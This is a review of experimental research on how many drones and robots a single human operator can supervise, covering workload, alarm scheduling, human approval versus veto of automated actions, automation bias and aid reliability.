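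In their first experiment, Lewis and colleagues compared a display with no alarms, one that listed every robot with a problem, and one that showed a single alarm at a time, oldest first. All the faults were equally hard to fix, so in theory it shouldn't have mattered whether the operator or the display chose the order. The total time robots waited for a response to their faults during a session was 1,210 seconds with no alarms, 1,120 with single alarms and 933 with the full list. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant. People also reached victims sooner with the full list than with either other display, but they didn't find more victims.

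In the second experiment, some faults took longer to fix than others. This gave the computer a chance to improve on people's choices, because doing the shortest job first gets the most jobs done. Thirty people tried the full list, single alarms in order of arrival, and single alarms with the shortest job first. They fixed an average of 17.8 faults with the full list, 17.0 with the shortest job first and 15.7 in order of arrival. Showing the shortest job first was therefore better than showing alarms in order of arrival, but no better than letting people choose from the full list.

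The one advantage of single alarms was that people missed fewer victims. They missed 15 with the full list, 13 with the shortest job first and 11 in order of arrival, perhaps because single alarms reduced the time they spent monitoring and choosing robots. But after selecting a robot with a victim in view, they took about 50 per cent longer to mark the victim when alarms came in order of arrival than with the full list. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people who don't choose the next robot have to rebuild their picture of its surroundings, or that they resist an order that conflicts with their own plans.

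In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) found a similar problem using a more elaborate scheduler. They modelled how people had managed eight robots in a timed search, then used the model to calculate which robot the operator should help at each stage. People gained a point for each object collected and lost a point for each robot lost. The model predicted that following the schedule would raise their average score by nearly three points.

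Twelve new users then tried three versions of the system. In the first, they chose robots themselves. In the second, they chose with the computer's recommendations highlighted. In the third, they pressed a "Next" button and took whichever robot the computer selected. Scores did not differ significantly, though the average was lowest when the computer chose. Interactions in that version also took 1.6 seconds longer than when users made their own choices, apparently because they sometimes needed extra time to understand why a robot needed help.

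The model was based on the assumption that changing the order of jobs wouldn't change how long each one took. When Crandall and colleagues entered the longer interaction times, its predictions matched the results reasonably well. They had already corrected the model once, because a computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive and shortened the task's visual search from 20 seconds to 15. A schedule that depends on such details will need regular checking against current measurements.

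Eight of the 12 users liked the highlighted recommendations best, and eight liked the automatic selection least. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they would otherwise have missed. With highlighting, users' choices matched the computer's about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent without advice. Automatic selection did lower users' reported workload, which might matter in a long shift. For short, busy missions, the two studies support showing people which vehicles need help and leaving the final choice to them.

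### Simulating the delays together

A discrete-event simulation follows a simulated operator and fleet from one event to the next, so it can show how delays affect one another, which a formula with one average for each delay can't. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme built one from records of what happens to a vehicle during an interaction, what happens to it when it is left alone, how long the operator takes to turn to the next vehicle, and which vehicle they choose.

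In each cycle, the program draws a switching time from the records and lets every vehicle continue for that long. It then picks a vehicle the way real operators did, draws an interaction from the records and moves the clock forward by its length, while the rest of the fleet keeps working or waiting. When the interaction ends, the program draws a new sequence of events for that vehicle to follow unattended. Queues therefore form whenever several vehicles need help at once. The average of thousands of runs estimates how many tasks a fleet will complete and how many vehicles it will lose.

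To test the simulation, the researchers had 64 people supervise two, four, six or eight simulated vehicles. They built it from the records of the 16 people who had the most basic system and used it to predict how the other 48 would do with better software. The predictions for an image-recognition aid, which saved about five seconds per search, were good at every team size. Another improvement let vehicles choose their own destinations unless the operator objected. For this, the simulation predicted the number of objects collected well but underestimated losses with two vehicles. People may have trusted the software too much, which the model could not represent.

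Later simulations included more of the operator's behaviour. When Donmez and colleagues added the link between high utilisation and longer waits, their model reproduced the data more accurately and made better predictions for other teams. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, extended the method to mixed fleets. The model predicted that design changes could cut average waits by 30 per cent, and that waits would get longer when the time needed to help different vehicles varied by more than 40 per cent. Nehme then tested some of the recommended changes with real users, and the results supported the predicted benefit.

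## Testing operators with more vehicles to find where performance fails

Formulas and simulations predict when an operator will run out of time. Researchers check those predictions by giving people more and more vehicles until performance fails. The limit they find depends heavily on what they count as failure.

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested 15 active-duty drone pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. Each pilot controlled one, three and five simulated aircraft in separate 40-minute sessions. The pilots had to send each aircraft to points on a map, keep it circling there for four or five minutes, and steer it clear of other traffic.

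| Measure | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Missions per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Unnecessary circling per mission | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Failures to keep a safe distance | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |

Pilots completed the most missions with five aircraft, but the most missions per aircraft with three. With five, unnecessary circling added up to about 45 minutes a session, or 23 per cent of the available flying time. The pilots thought three was about the most they could comfortably manage.

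### What each measure misses

Employers care most about task results, but the worst results are rare. Pilots in the NASA experiment failed to keep a safe distance in only three of 265 planned conflicts. None of these failures happened with one aircraft, but the true failure rate with one aircraft could still be as high as 3.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so these counts can't show whether five aircraft are more dangerous than one. Most researchers don't record such failures. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviewed about 100 papers and found very few that measured collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations.

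Reaction times to unexpected events are easier to collect, but they partly measure how good the alarm is. When only one aircraft was in conflict, the NASA pilots responded about as quickly supervising five aircraft as one, because a sound alerted them. When two aircraft had conflicts at once, pilots took about 17 seconds to steer the one already on the main display and about 29 seconds to steer the other. Some didn't notice the other conflict until its alarm became more urgent. No sound signaled the end of a conflict, and pilots with several aircraft were slower to put one back on course. A test in which every problem sets off an alarm will make large fleets look easier to supervise than they are. Average reaction times also leave out operators who never react.

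The usual guideline of keeping utilisation below 70 per cent rests on the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cited. The simple queue described earlier supports a limit of roughly that size, but not 70 per cent exactly, because waits grow faster and faster as utilisation rises, with no sudden change at 70. The average wait is 1.5 times the length of a job at 60 per cent utilisation, 2.3 times at 70, four times at 80 and nine times at 90. An operator could plan for more than 70 per cent if the vehicles can safely wait several minutes, but should plan for less if they can hardly wait at all.

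The percentage also depends on what counts as being busy. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, studied six pilots from Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, as they supervised simulated deliveries. With about 76 drones in the air, the pilots clicked on a display, consulted a document or asked a question an average of 206 times an hour. If each of those actions took two seconds, their utilisation was 11 per cent, far below the 70 per cent guideline. But eye trackers showed that they looked at their displays for about 80 per cent of the recorded time, which puts them above the guideline if looking counts as being busy.

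Researchers most often measure workload by asking people about it. The standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), asks for ratings of mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and one's own performance. It is inexpensive and can detect strain that doesn't yet affect results. However, people fill it in afterwards, when they may have forgotten how the hardest minutes felt. Asking during the task avoids that problem, but the order of the tests can still affect the ratings. Wing's pilots rated their workload slightly lower with about 76 drones than with about 30, probably because they had all supervised the smaller fleet first. Many said that early on they hadn't known what to expect. ASSURE's reviewers concluded that research on supervising several drones relies too heavily on people's own assessments.

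Body sensors can track workload continuously without interrupting the operator. The Wing pilots wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate and breathing, eye-tracking glasses, muscle sensors on their forearms and a microphone. Software converted the signals into a workload score from 0 to 100. Scores below 20 counted as underload, and scores of 60 or more counted as overload. Adams's group also used sensors in the field exercise with the large swarm.

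The cut-offs between a good level of workload and overload or underload are the method's weak point. Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017), in *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, wrote that defining them objectively remained a challenge. A score that doesn't change is also ambiguous, because either the workload is steady or the sensors are missing changes. The Wing pilots' scores rose slightly when a crewed aircraft came near, so the sensors were detecting at least some changes.

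### How many vehicles people managed

The earlier figure of up to twelve cruise missiles per person comes from an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them when the plan changed. With 16, they did worse on three objective measures and had poorer situation awareness. Performance therefore dropped somewhere between 12 and 16, but the experiment didn't test the numbers in between, so it can't show exactly where.

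People who also had to steer reached their limit sooner. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and Velagapudi report on people who used four, eight or twelve robots to search for disaster victims. When people both steered the robots and controlled their cameras, they did better with eight robots than with four or twelve. Workload rose and performance per robot fell with each increase, so doubling the team from four to eight produced less than twice the results. Because only three team sizes were compared, the best number could be anywhere from five to eleven.

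Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, worked with experienced military drone operators and redesigned the displays as they went. At first, each of five operators monitored the health of five aircraft by comparing 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. Checking each aircraft took five minutes. The operators found the job exhausting within an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

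The researchers then showed all the aircraft at once and had the software mark abnormal readings. Operators now noticed most faults in about five seconds and did as well with ten aircraft as with five. When the researchers grouped the readings into four indicators per aircraft and kept adding aircraft, the operators felt they were losing control at the seventeenth. With a single icon per aircraft and an alert for route deviations, they managed 15 to 17.

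Finally, the researchers added graphs to help operators find the cause of a fault. The time this took fell from an average of 13 minutes to less than five in nearly all cases. But the operators spent more of their attention on finding causes and managed only ten aircraft. The same five people had managed 5, 10 or about 15 aircraft, depending on the display and on whether they had to explain a fault or just notice it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the operators tried each version in turn, at least a month apart.

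Using the cameras was much harder. Porat and colleagues asked ten experts to use three self-flying drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. The scenarios lasted only four minutes, but seven of the ten gave up before the end, and the other three partly succeeded.

One operator could manage three drones when they all watched the same building and the operator had better tools, such as a command that moved a camera through a list of points. With this setup, lone operators missed 3 per cent of the vehicles entering or leaving, compared with 1 per cent for a team of three. But the team took 13 minutes to settle into a routine, while one person took three and a half, and it reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for one person. With four drones, lone operators felt lost, and some stopped looking at one of the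 video feeds.

A figure of four aircraft also comes from work at NASA's Langley Research Center, but the evidence for it is weaker. Aerospace America reported that the researchers flew five real drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one. They then simulated one person monitoring several aircraft and used still images of the display to ask operators about ten. The operators worried that ten would present too much information. A consultant who attended the researchers' presentation understood them to mean that more than four aircraft would be problematic. The researchers were less precise in their paper, writing that going from four to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. Because the operators saw ten aircraft only in still images, the figure of four is an informed opinion about where trouble would start rather than a measured limit.

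The Wing study tested by far the largest fleets. Each pilot did two one-hour sessions using Wing's own software, first with about 30 simulated drones in the air and then with an average of 76 and a peak of 96. During each session, a crewed aircraft approached, then two more did, and finally the weather turned bad. The average workload score never approached the overload threshold. It was 28.5 or 29.4 with the smaller fleets, depending on the number of launch sites, and 29.2 with the larger one.

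Adams and colleagues also ran a computer model of the pilots' workload. The standard version adds the same amount of workload for every drone, which they thought was wrong for drones that fly themselves. They replaced it with

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n),

where *a* is the workload from one drone and *n* is the number of drones. Under this formula, going from 30 drones to 76 raises the monitoring workload by about 17 per cent, although the fleet is two and a half times as large. The model still predicted average scores of 78 and 92, both well into overload. A company that had set its ratio from the model would have been much too cautious for this job.

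The most serious lapses had little to do with the size of the fleet. In the sessions with about 30 drones, a line of text changed to report high winds, and the pilots should have paused deliveries. Four of the six hadn't reacted after more than two minutes, and three still hadn't after nearly six. In the later session with the larger fleet, only one pilot was that slow. By then all the pilots had experienced one weather change, and the researchers had started telling them roughly when to expect it. Overall, the pilots answered more than 92 per cent of the situation-awareness questions correctly, because most of the questions came during easier parts of the session.

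Adams and colleagues show that one trained person can monitor many reliable drones when very few of them need individual help. Their evidence is too limited to support their broader conclusion that the results debunk the theory that more drones are bad for a pilot's performance. They tested only six people, who all supervised the larger fleet second, when they had more practice. Pilots also respond to crewed aircraft and bad weather in much the same way with 30 drones as with 76, by deciding whether to pause departures. The planned events didn't include faults in single drones, and handling those faults takes more work as the fleet grows.

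| Task | Vehicles tested | Managed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting missiles | 8, 12, 16 | 12 | Performance and situation awareness fell at 16 |
| Steering search robots and their cameras | 4, 8, 12 | 8 | Results got worse at 12 |
| Monitoring aircraft health | 5 to 20 | 15 to 17 | Operators felt they were losing control |
| Watching one building by video | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | Operators neglected the fourth drone |
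| Three separate video tasks | 3 | Fewer than 3 | Seven of ten people gave up |
| Flying missions among other traffic | 1, 3, 5 | About 3, in the pilots' opinion | Aircraft spent longer circling for no reason |
| Supervising deliveries | About 30 and 76 | 76 | No overload, but slow reactions to a weather report |

### Why the numbers differ

The software's share of the work explains much of the variation. Wang and colleagues tested the full search task and also its two halves separately, with some people only sending the robots exploring and others only controlling cameras on robots that followed set paths. In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) concluded that steering limited the number of robots a person could supervise, so it was the best part to automate, leaving people to identify the victims.

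In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) then tested automatic route planning with pairs of operators who ran 24 robots between them. The automatic planning improved the results, but there were signs that it weakened the operators' situation awareness. Performance can also depend on whether the software waits for approval before acting, which Ruff and colleagues tested in 2002.

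When vehicles work together, the operator also has to manage the interactions between them. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones relatively manageable but had more trouble with more than six. The researchers attributed this mainly to the growing number of interactions between drones. Three drones form three pairs, and six form 15. Participants could reduce this work by grouping drones into teams and managing each team as a unit.

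The pace of events varied even more than the number of vehicles. Most of Porat's operators abandoned the three-drone task, which had eight events in four minutes, or 120 an hour. The NASA pilots had six conflicts and two urgent camera jobs in 40 minutes, or 12 an hour, on top of their routine missions. The Wing pilots had three approaching aircraft and one change in the weather, or four an hour. The tasks and software also differed, so pace alone can't account for the results, but the number of vehicles one person can supervise at four events an hour is a poor guide to the number they can supervise at 120.

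Training also matters. Porat's operators had years of experience with military drones, and Wing's pilots knew the software from their daily work. In most of the studies that ASSURE reviewed, the participants had no piloting experience. Results from novices may underestimate what trained staff can do, while a company's own pilots may perform better than new recruits would in their first week.

The realism of the test can matter as much. ASSURE's reviewers found that most simulators didn't model realistic aircraft control, and they found no field studies of the kinds of missions companies now plan. If simulated drones never lose their radio links, operators have more time than they might with real drones.

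Anyone testing a ratio of vehicles to operators for their own operation can avoid several of these problems. They can decide in advance what counts as failure, and test more vehicles than they intend to use, because a test in which everyone copes shows only that the limit is above the number tested. Half the operators should start with the larger fleet, so that practice doesn't hide the effect of fleet size. The test should include faults in individual vehicles, several problems at once, and at least one important change that doesn't set off an alarm. It should also require operators to find the cause of a fault if their real job does.

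### When the fleet changes size

Most of these experiments kept the fleet the same size during a session, but real fleets grow and shrink as vehicles launch, land and break down. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching, using the task in which people had to spot the colour of a vanishing drone. In their first study, 16 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by no more than two between clips. In the second, 18 people watched 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16.

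People's workload ratings tended to stay high after small reductions in the number of drones and low after small increases. For example, people who had just watched 10 drones often rated 12 as less demanding than when they had already been watching 12. These small changes made little difference to accuracy. When the number changed by eight or twelve drones, the effect on ratings faded, but people became less accurate after increases and slightly more accurate after decreases.

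Hunt and colleagues suggest that the strain of watching a larger group lingers after a small cut in its size, while a big change gives people a shock that resets their workload. A simpler possible explanation for the ratings is that people, who gave a score from 1 to 7 after every clip, adjusted too little from their previous score. That would make ratings too high after a small cut and too low after a small increase without affecting accuracy, which roughly matches the results.

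The loss of accuracy after a large increase can't be explained that way, and it matters more in practice. Several people also said that sudden increases made them stressed or panicked. Hunt and colleagues recommend adding drones in small steps where possible and removing them in larger steps. This precaution is easy to take, but the evidence for it comes from members of the public who only had to watch.

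### When there is too little to do

Hooey and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to passive monitoring and that long periods of low workload can make them complacent. Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) studied this in a four-hour experiment, reported in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Each person monitored four simulated drones and chose areas for them to search, according to MIT News. Software scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and people had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

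People were distracted for almost half the time and found it harder to focus as the hours passed. Even so, their reaction times to events generally got shorter. The best performer paid attention for most of the experiment. The runner-up scored only 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it, because this person switched back to the task often enough to help the software when necessary. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

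Regular checks can work nearly as well as constant watching if the problems aren't urgent. An operator who looks at the screen every two minutes will notice a silent fault after one minute on average and two at most. That delay may be fine for a drone hovering safely because its route is blocked, but not for one about to hit something.

Keeping people busy is also only a partial answer. In *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, an MIT thesis on a long mission of the same kind, people with higher utilisation were better at finding and destroying targets but interfered with the software's tracking. People who paid more attention did better overall, especially at tracking. Compared with people who had a moderate workload in an earlier study, those in the low-workload mission did better in some respects and worse in others, so low workload is a risk to performance but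 doesn't always reduce it.

The Wing study offers some newer evidence, though its sessions lasted only an hour. Workload scores from the sensors tended to fall from one quiet period to the next, going from 34 to 28 to 25 in the sessions with 24 launch sites and about 30 drones. With the larger fleet, the average score briefly dropped below 20, the threshold for underload.

The pilots' own ratings with the larger fleet averaged 18, also below the threshold, but that average is misleading because it combines seven kinds of workload, including speech and whole-body movement, which the job hardly involves. The lowest possible rating for each kind counts as 14 out of 100, so the threshold is also close to the bottom of the scale. The rating for mental workload alone was 24, which is still low. Nobody in the study worked long enough to show what happens in the fourth hour of a shift.

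Giving a bored operator more vehicles sometimes helps. When two of Porat's operators shared two drones, they found the work so calm that it was boring. People who ran both drones alone found it challenging but not overwhelming, and missed about as few vehicles as the pairs did. Adding vehicles helps when each one brings a steady amount of work. If a fleet needs no help for half an hour and then several drones have problems at once, adding more will barely relieve the boredom and will make the busy minutes worse.

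## Choosing between human approval and human veto

Software can plan a new route for a drone or pick out a target, but someone has to decide whether it may act without the operator's approval. That choice affects how much of the operator's time each vehicle takes and determines what a vehicle does when the operator is busy with another one.

### From manual control to full automation

Engineers often describe the options on a ten-level scale. In the version that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the person does everything at level 1, and at level 10 the computer makes every decision and ignores the person. At level 5, called management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time.

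In this example, a drone has stopped in front of a crane and needs a new route. The times in the table are invented and are based on a ten-second route check.

| Level | What the operator does | Operator's time | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, manual | Works out a route and enters it | 60 s | The drone keeps hovering |
| 2 to 4, suggestions | Checks the computer's suggestions and enters one | 30 s | The drone keeps hovering |
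| 5, consent | Checks the proposed route and approves it | 12 s | The drone keeps hovering |
| 6, exception | Checks the proposed route and vetoes it if it is wrong | 10 s, or none without a check | The drone takes the route when the time runs out |
| 7 to 9, acting first | Reads a report afterwards, if the computer sends one | A few seconds, plus any correction | The drone has already taken the route |
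| 10, full automation | Nothing | None | The drone has already taken the route |

Switching from consent (human approval) to exception (human veto) saves an operator only two seconds if they still check every route, and much more time if some routes go unchecked.

A level describes how automated one task is, so a single drone can operate at several levels at once. In the MIT experiment with four strike drones, the most automated version fired weapons at level 6 but left all rerouting to the operator. A company that says its fleet operates by human consent should therefore specify which decisions need approval.

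According to Chen and colleagues, airline pilots surveyed in 1998 mostly preferred automation that needed their approval before acting. When they were short of time or busy, or when the task was very complex or not critical, they preferred automation that acted unless they vetoed it. But a later simulation found that pilots short of time often missed conflicts before giving their approval, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

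### Four strikes at once

Suppose four drones announce strikes at the same moment. The operator has 30 seconds to veto any of them, and checking a target takes ten seconds. The operator can check only three targets in that time, so the fourth strike goes ahead unchecked, even though the operator has the authority to veto it. Under management by consent, the fourth drone would wait 30 seconds while the operator checked the other targets, and could strike after 40 seconds if the operator approved.

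Three checks take up the whole veto period, so if the operator takes five seconds to notice the announcements, there is time for only two. The number of actions one person can check is the time left in the veto period after noticing the announcements, divided by the time per check and rounded down.

A 40-second veto period would be long enough to review all four strikes if the operator noticed them immediately, but it would delay every correct strike unless the operator could release it early. Alternatively, each countdown could start only when the operator opens that strike. The system would then work by consent for any strike still in the queue.

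The choice between approval and veto depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the software is right 95 per cent of the time. Under human veto, actions that nobody has checked go ahead and 5 per cent of them are wrong, while under human approval they wait and the other 95 per cent are delayed needlessly. Veto is therefore better only if a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as delaying a right one. It should suit flying home on a low battery, because an unnecessary return wastes a few minutes and a late one could mean a crash. It would almost never suit a strike that might kill the wrong people.

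### How consent and exception compared

Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared human approval ("management by consent"), human veto ("management by exception") and manual control in 2002. People searched for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. The decision aid was always right in some conditions and right 95 per cent of the time in others.

Chen and colleagues report that consent produced the most targets destroyed per missile fired and the least damage to the aircraft. Situation awareness was also best with consent, then manual control, then exception. Situation awareness fell as the number of aircraft rose, most steeply under manual control.

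When the aid was imperfect, at 95 per cent reliability, people who had to approve its proposals double-checked them and reported a higher workload than people who could veto them. Extra aircraft also seem to have made the aid's mistakes harder to catch. *Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations* (Coovert, Prewett and colleagues, 2010) reports in a summary of the results that people with one aircraft made the fewest errors in rejecting bad advice. People with two had the best targeting accuracy, and people with four reported the highest workload.

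A 2004 study by Ruff and others, with two or four aircraft, found no significant difference in performance between consent and exception. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* nevertheless cites it, along with the earlier study that favored consent, as evidence for consent. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people working by exception usually carried out the announced action themselves before the countdown ended, so in practice they used exception much like consent.

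A follow-up experiment kept the number of aircraft at four and varied the countdown. Shorter countdowns raised workload and worsened performance, but consent and exception still did not differ significantly. A veto period that is too short can therefore add to the workload the automation was supposed to reduce. Coovert and colleagues concluded that, in the 2004 study, the reliability of the automation mattered more than its level.

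In the MIT experiment, people with a 30-second veto over weapons, a form of management by exception, had the highest scores. In the busier session, they scored significantly better only than people using the active software, which suggested changes to the schedule. Chen and colleagues treat that software as the closest to management by consent, but it didn't propose strikes for approval, so the experiment didn't directly compare consent with exception.

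In their summary, Mitchell and colleagues also link the veto to more strikes on targets that commanders had withdrawn. The evidence that a veto causes such strikes is weak, because the experiment recorded only eight, seven of them in the busier session, and the differences between the four versions were not statistically significant. People who fired by hand also made this mistake.

Requiring approval takes up much of the operator's time when the software asks often. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2013), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that frequent prompts to consider new plans could raise workload and worsen performance. If every small improvement in a route needs a ten-second check, six drones that each propose one a minute will take up all of the operator's time. Letting the software make minor changes on its own would leave more time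 to check the important ones.

### When people stop checking

Approval protects against mistakes only if the operator checks the machine's suggestion before approving it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such suggestions without enough checking. Complacency, a closely related problem, is the tendency to stop monitoring a system because it usually works.

Dunlap and colleagues saw automation bias in a 2006 test of a system for supervising four, six or eight combat drones. The software proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. The researchers wrote that operators had become used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". At higher levels of automation, operators destroyed more objects that weren't targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

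In the earlier example, an operator who spends two seconds approving each of the four strikes finishes in eight seconds. All four then go ahead sooner than they would have under human veto, and the log records a person's approval of each one.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes US Air Force research in which participants assigned jobs to several simulated drones and changed their routes. When the routing was highly automated, participants became complacent and tended to miss errors that came after a run of correct routes. Unreliable routing did less damage when people did more of the work themselves. Chen and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which people became complacent when they had several tasks but not when they had only one. This is a particular concern for fleet supervisors, who nearly always have several tasks.

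People can also trust automation too little. In one series of experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, people who judged an image before seeing the computer's answer tended to stick with their own judgement, even when it was worse. When people saw both together, they tended to rely on the computer too much. In another study, 84 per cent of the people who knew that a target-detection aid outperformed them still tended not to use it. Asking operators to decide first might therefore reduce automation bias, but it takes longer and they may reject good advice.

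Automation bias is hard to isolate outside a laboratory. In Iraq in 2003, for example, US Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. *Automation Architecture* attributes the shootdowns to automation bias in a system that gave crews about 15 seconds to veto an attack. But it also reports that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the crews lacked training. And if a check took ten seconds, even an alert operator would have had time for only one.

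A manager can test whether operators check what they approve by mixing known errors into a simulated shift and counting how many the operators reject. The test should run at the normal pace and with the full fleet, since someone who catches every error with one drone may miss some with eight.

### How reliable an aid has to be

The usual guideline comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's synthesis of earlier studies. Chen and colleagues quote its conclusion that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than no aid. That figure marks roughly where an aid starts to help and does not measure whether the result is safe. If ten drones each make six proposals an hour, an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time will produce 18 wrong proposals an hour, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time will still produce three.

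An aid can also give useful advice but be too unreliable to save time. In an early experiment in the Air Force series, people supervising one or three drones took longer to complete the routing task when automation was high, because they spent so long checking the imperfect aid's advice.

More accurate aids also make people less watchful. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it came from a highly accurate aid. The more accurate aid can still be safer. Suppose an aid makes 100 proposals a day. If it is right 95 per cent of the time and the operator catches three of its five errors, two get through. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, only one error gets through even if the operator catches none and so adds no protection.

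False alarms and missed problems also affect people differently. Frequent false alarms make people slower or less willing to respond to alarms, including real ones. Missed problems make people watch the raw information more closely, which takes attention away from their other tasks. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which these effects were largely separate, but in a 2007 study, false alarms hurt performance on the task with the alarm more than misses did and hurt other tasks at least as much, apparently because people lost trust in the whole system.

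Even accurate software can raise more false alarms than real ones if faults are rare. Suppose software checks drones 1,000 times and ten of those checks involve a real fault. If it detects 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other checks, it will produce about ten real alarms and 50 false ones. If the operator spends ten seconds on each alarm, the false ones will take more than eight minutes. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce that time, but the software would miss more faults.

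Lees and Lee found in 2007 that even alarms that required no response increased trust, and made people more likely to respond to later alarms, when people could understand what had caused them. An alert that a drone has come close to a wall may therefore do little harm if the operator can see the wall, but operators are more likely to ignore the next alert after one with no visible cause.

### Automation that adapts to the operator

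If requiring approval overloads busy operators and relying on a veto makes idle ones complacent, the software could switch between the two as the workload changes. Wilson and Russell tested a related idea using physiological signals from people who were identifying targets for a combat drone. Mitchell and colleagues report that extra help when workload was high led to more hits and fewer missed weapon-release points. However, the system helped by slowing the aircraft and didn't take over any work. Slowing down may be impossible when a drone has a deadline, and in a fleet it could delay other vehicles.

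Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments that used performance as the trigger instead. The software tracked how well people did on several tasks and gave them more help with analysing images when their performance fell. People did better on image analysis and some other tasks than with a fixed level of automation, and they preferred the adaptive version. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, because people performed well with the extra help and so rarely met the conditions for losing it. When the researchers then made it easier for the level to drop, image analysis was still faster and more accurate than with a fixed level.

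A further experiment tested whether the software had to respond to performance. The level of automation changed with performance for one group and on a timer for the other. The two groups, 24 participants in total, did about equally well, so the earlier benefit may have come partly from the changes themselves, which could have kept people alert. But the test was small, and the performance-based group had significantly more changes, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for adapting to the operator.

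Changing levels also means that operators have to remember what the software is currently allowed to do. In other experiments in the series, people did better when assigning jobs and planning routes had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Ruff and Calhoun attribute some of the errors to people acting on a mistaken belief about the current setting. An operator who thinks a drone is waiting for approval when it is counting down to a strike might not veto the strike in time.

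Operators who choose the level themselves remember the setting more easily, but choosing takes time. When Ruff and Calhoun compared operator choice with automatic adaptation, people who made their own choices were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display and took slightly longer to analyze images. More extraverted people tended to choose exception over consent, and less extraverted people did the reverse. If operators can set their own level, a vehicle-to-operator ratio tested with one group may not suit another.

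### Explaining what the vehicles are doing

A proposal is easier to check if the operator knows the reason for it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study in which people understood software's plans for several aircraft but not the reasons behind them. The participants couldn't judge whether the plans were good or predict the effects of changing them.

Explanations take time to read, however. If ten drones each explain a decision every five minutes and each explanation takes 15 seconds, the operator will spend half of every hour reading.

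*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) reports signs of this overload that appeared during the design of a display for search drones. When a drone flew into mist, for example, the display reported the mist and explained why the drone was flying lower and slower. Twenty-six students from a course on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions, including one in which a drone mistook a ball for a person and followed it. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students couldn't understand or check them all. The exercise didn't include a version without explanations, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the explanations rather than the events.

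The researchers then put each explanation in a single box with the video frames behind the drone's decision, so that the operator could check it without searching the screen. They showed the full box only when the drone's confidence fell below a threshold. For other decisions, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting on its own. After further user studies, they recommended adjusting the amount of detail, leaving out technical flight changes, using icons and animation more than text, and prioritising behaviour that could endanger the mission.

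If only one decision in ten needed a full explanation, the reading time in the example would fall from 30 minutes an hour to three. But the method depends on drones reporting low confidence when they are wrong. If a drone identified a ball as a person with high confidence, the operator would see only a coloured border and would have to spot the mistake in the video.

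## Commanding groups instead of single vehicles

An operator who must approve or veto each drone's actions separately can supervise only a small fleet, however good the software's proposals are. With a group command, one decision covers many vehicles. The more of the operator's work the command replaces, the larger the fleet can be.

### How the operator's effort grows with the fleet

Michael Lewis and colleagues sort commands by "command complexity", which is how the operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles. Sycara and Lewis describe three classes in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, written in the notation computer scientists use for the running time of programs.

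Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for five drones as for fifty, if software divides the area among them. That effort is constant, or O(1), whereas setting a separate route for each drone takes effort proportional to the number of drones, or O(n).

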